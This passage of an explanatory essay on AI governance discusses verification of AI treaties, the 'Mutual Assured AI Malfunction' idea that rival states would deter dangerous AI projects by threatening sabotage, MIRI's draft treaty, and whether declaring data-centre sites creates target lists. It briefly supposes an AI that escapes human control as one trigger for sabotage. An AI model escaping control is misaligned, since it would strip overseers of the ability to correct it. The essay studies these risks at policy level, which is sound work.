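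Baker and colleagues advise against letting an international agency collect its own intelligence, because spying would expose its members to new risks. An agency that spied would also have trouble convincing hosts that its visits were harmless. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office would hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. The host might find these interviewers less threatening than a rival's officers, but they would still report to the rival.

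### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect rival states to restrain each other's AI projects without inspectors or a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, set out this view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals would sabotage a state's project if it seemed close to building an AI that would give it lasting dominance, or if the AI seemed likely to escape human control. Rivals might begin with covert tampering, move on to cyberattacks and eventually bomb the data centres. The three expect this threat to make each state hold back.

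Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and think the leading AI states are already in this position. The idea is somewhat plausible, since large data centres are hard to hide and depend on power and cooling that an attacker could cut off. States have also sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes, so a threat to sabotage an AI project is believable.

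The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker in other respects. A government knows when a nuclear bomb has exploded on its territory, but it may not know when a rival's AI has become intolerably dangerous. An important advance might be a better training method, which requires no new construction that satellites could detect. Sabotage might only delay a project if its developers had kept copies of the model elsewhere. An American attack on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could start a war between nuclear powers, so each might doubt that the other would attack.

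The sabotage at Karaj delayed Iran's centrifuge production but also left a gap in the inspectors' records. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project could likewise lose sight of what survives and then have to decide, with worse information, whether to attack again.

Inspections might make deterrence safer by showing that a suspicious project was harmless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which could confirm that a project kept within agreed limits without revealing its code. But a government that expects sabotage has good reason to refuse a device attached to its chips, even if both sides have examined it carefully. These inspections will be harder to negotiate as states threaten each other's data centres more openly.

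MIRI's draft treaty relies first on export controls and sanctions against countries that keep pursuing superintelligence, but it also allows members to sabotage those countries' projects if needed. A country outside the treaty would face this threat without having had a say in the rules.

### Could site declarations become target lists?

An attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Iran has raised the same fear about nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and that countries can protect their data centres by shielding them and threatening retaliation.

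The precedent is only partly reassuring. Both superpowers had submarines that could retaliate even if an enemy destroyed every base on the list, but a country that loses its main data centres has no comparable reserve of computing power. The United States and China could still threaten nuclear retaliation against a bombing raid, but that threat would be much less credible against a cyberattack of uncertain origin. Countries without nuclear weapons would have even less protection.

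A better reply is that the list would reveal little about the largest sites. Many have their own substations or power plants next door, and satellites can see them. The list would help an attacker more if it included small, unnoticed sites, as it might under MIRI's 16-chip limit.

The work each site does is more sensitive than its address, because an attacker who wants to stop one project needs to know which of 200 data centres is running it. Baker and colleagues propose keeping that information inside the jointly guarded computers, so that inspectors would learn whether the work was allowed but not what it was. For smaller sites, chips that report only their general location could show that they were still in the country without giving an attacker an address. That would protect the sites as long as the reports were enough, but a challenge inspection would still require someone to visit the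 site.
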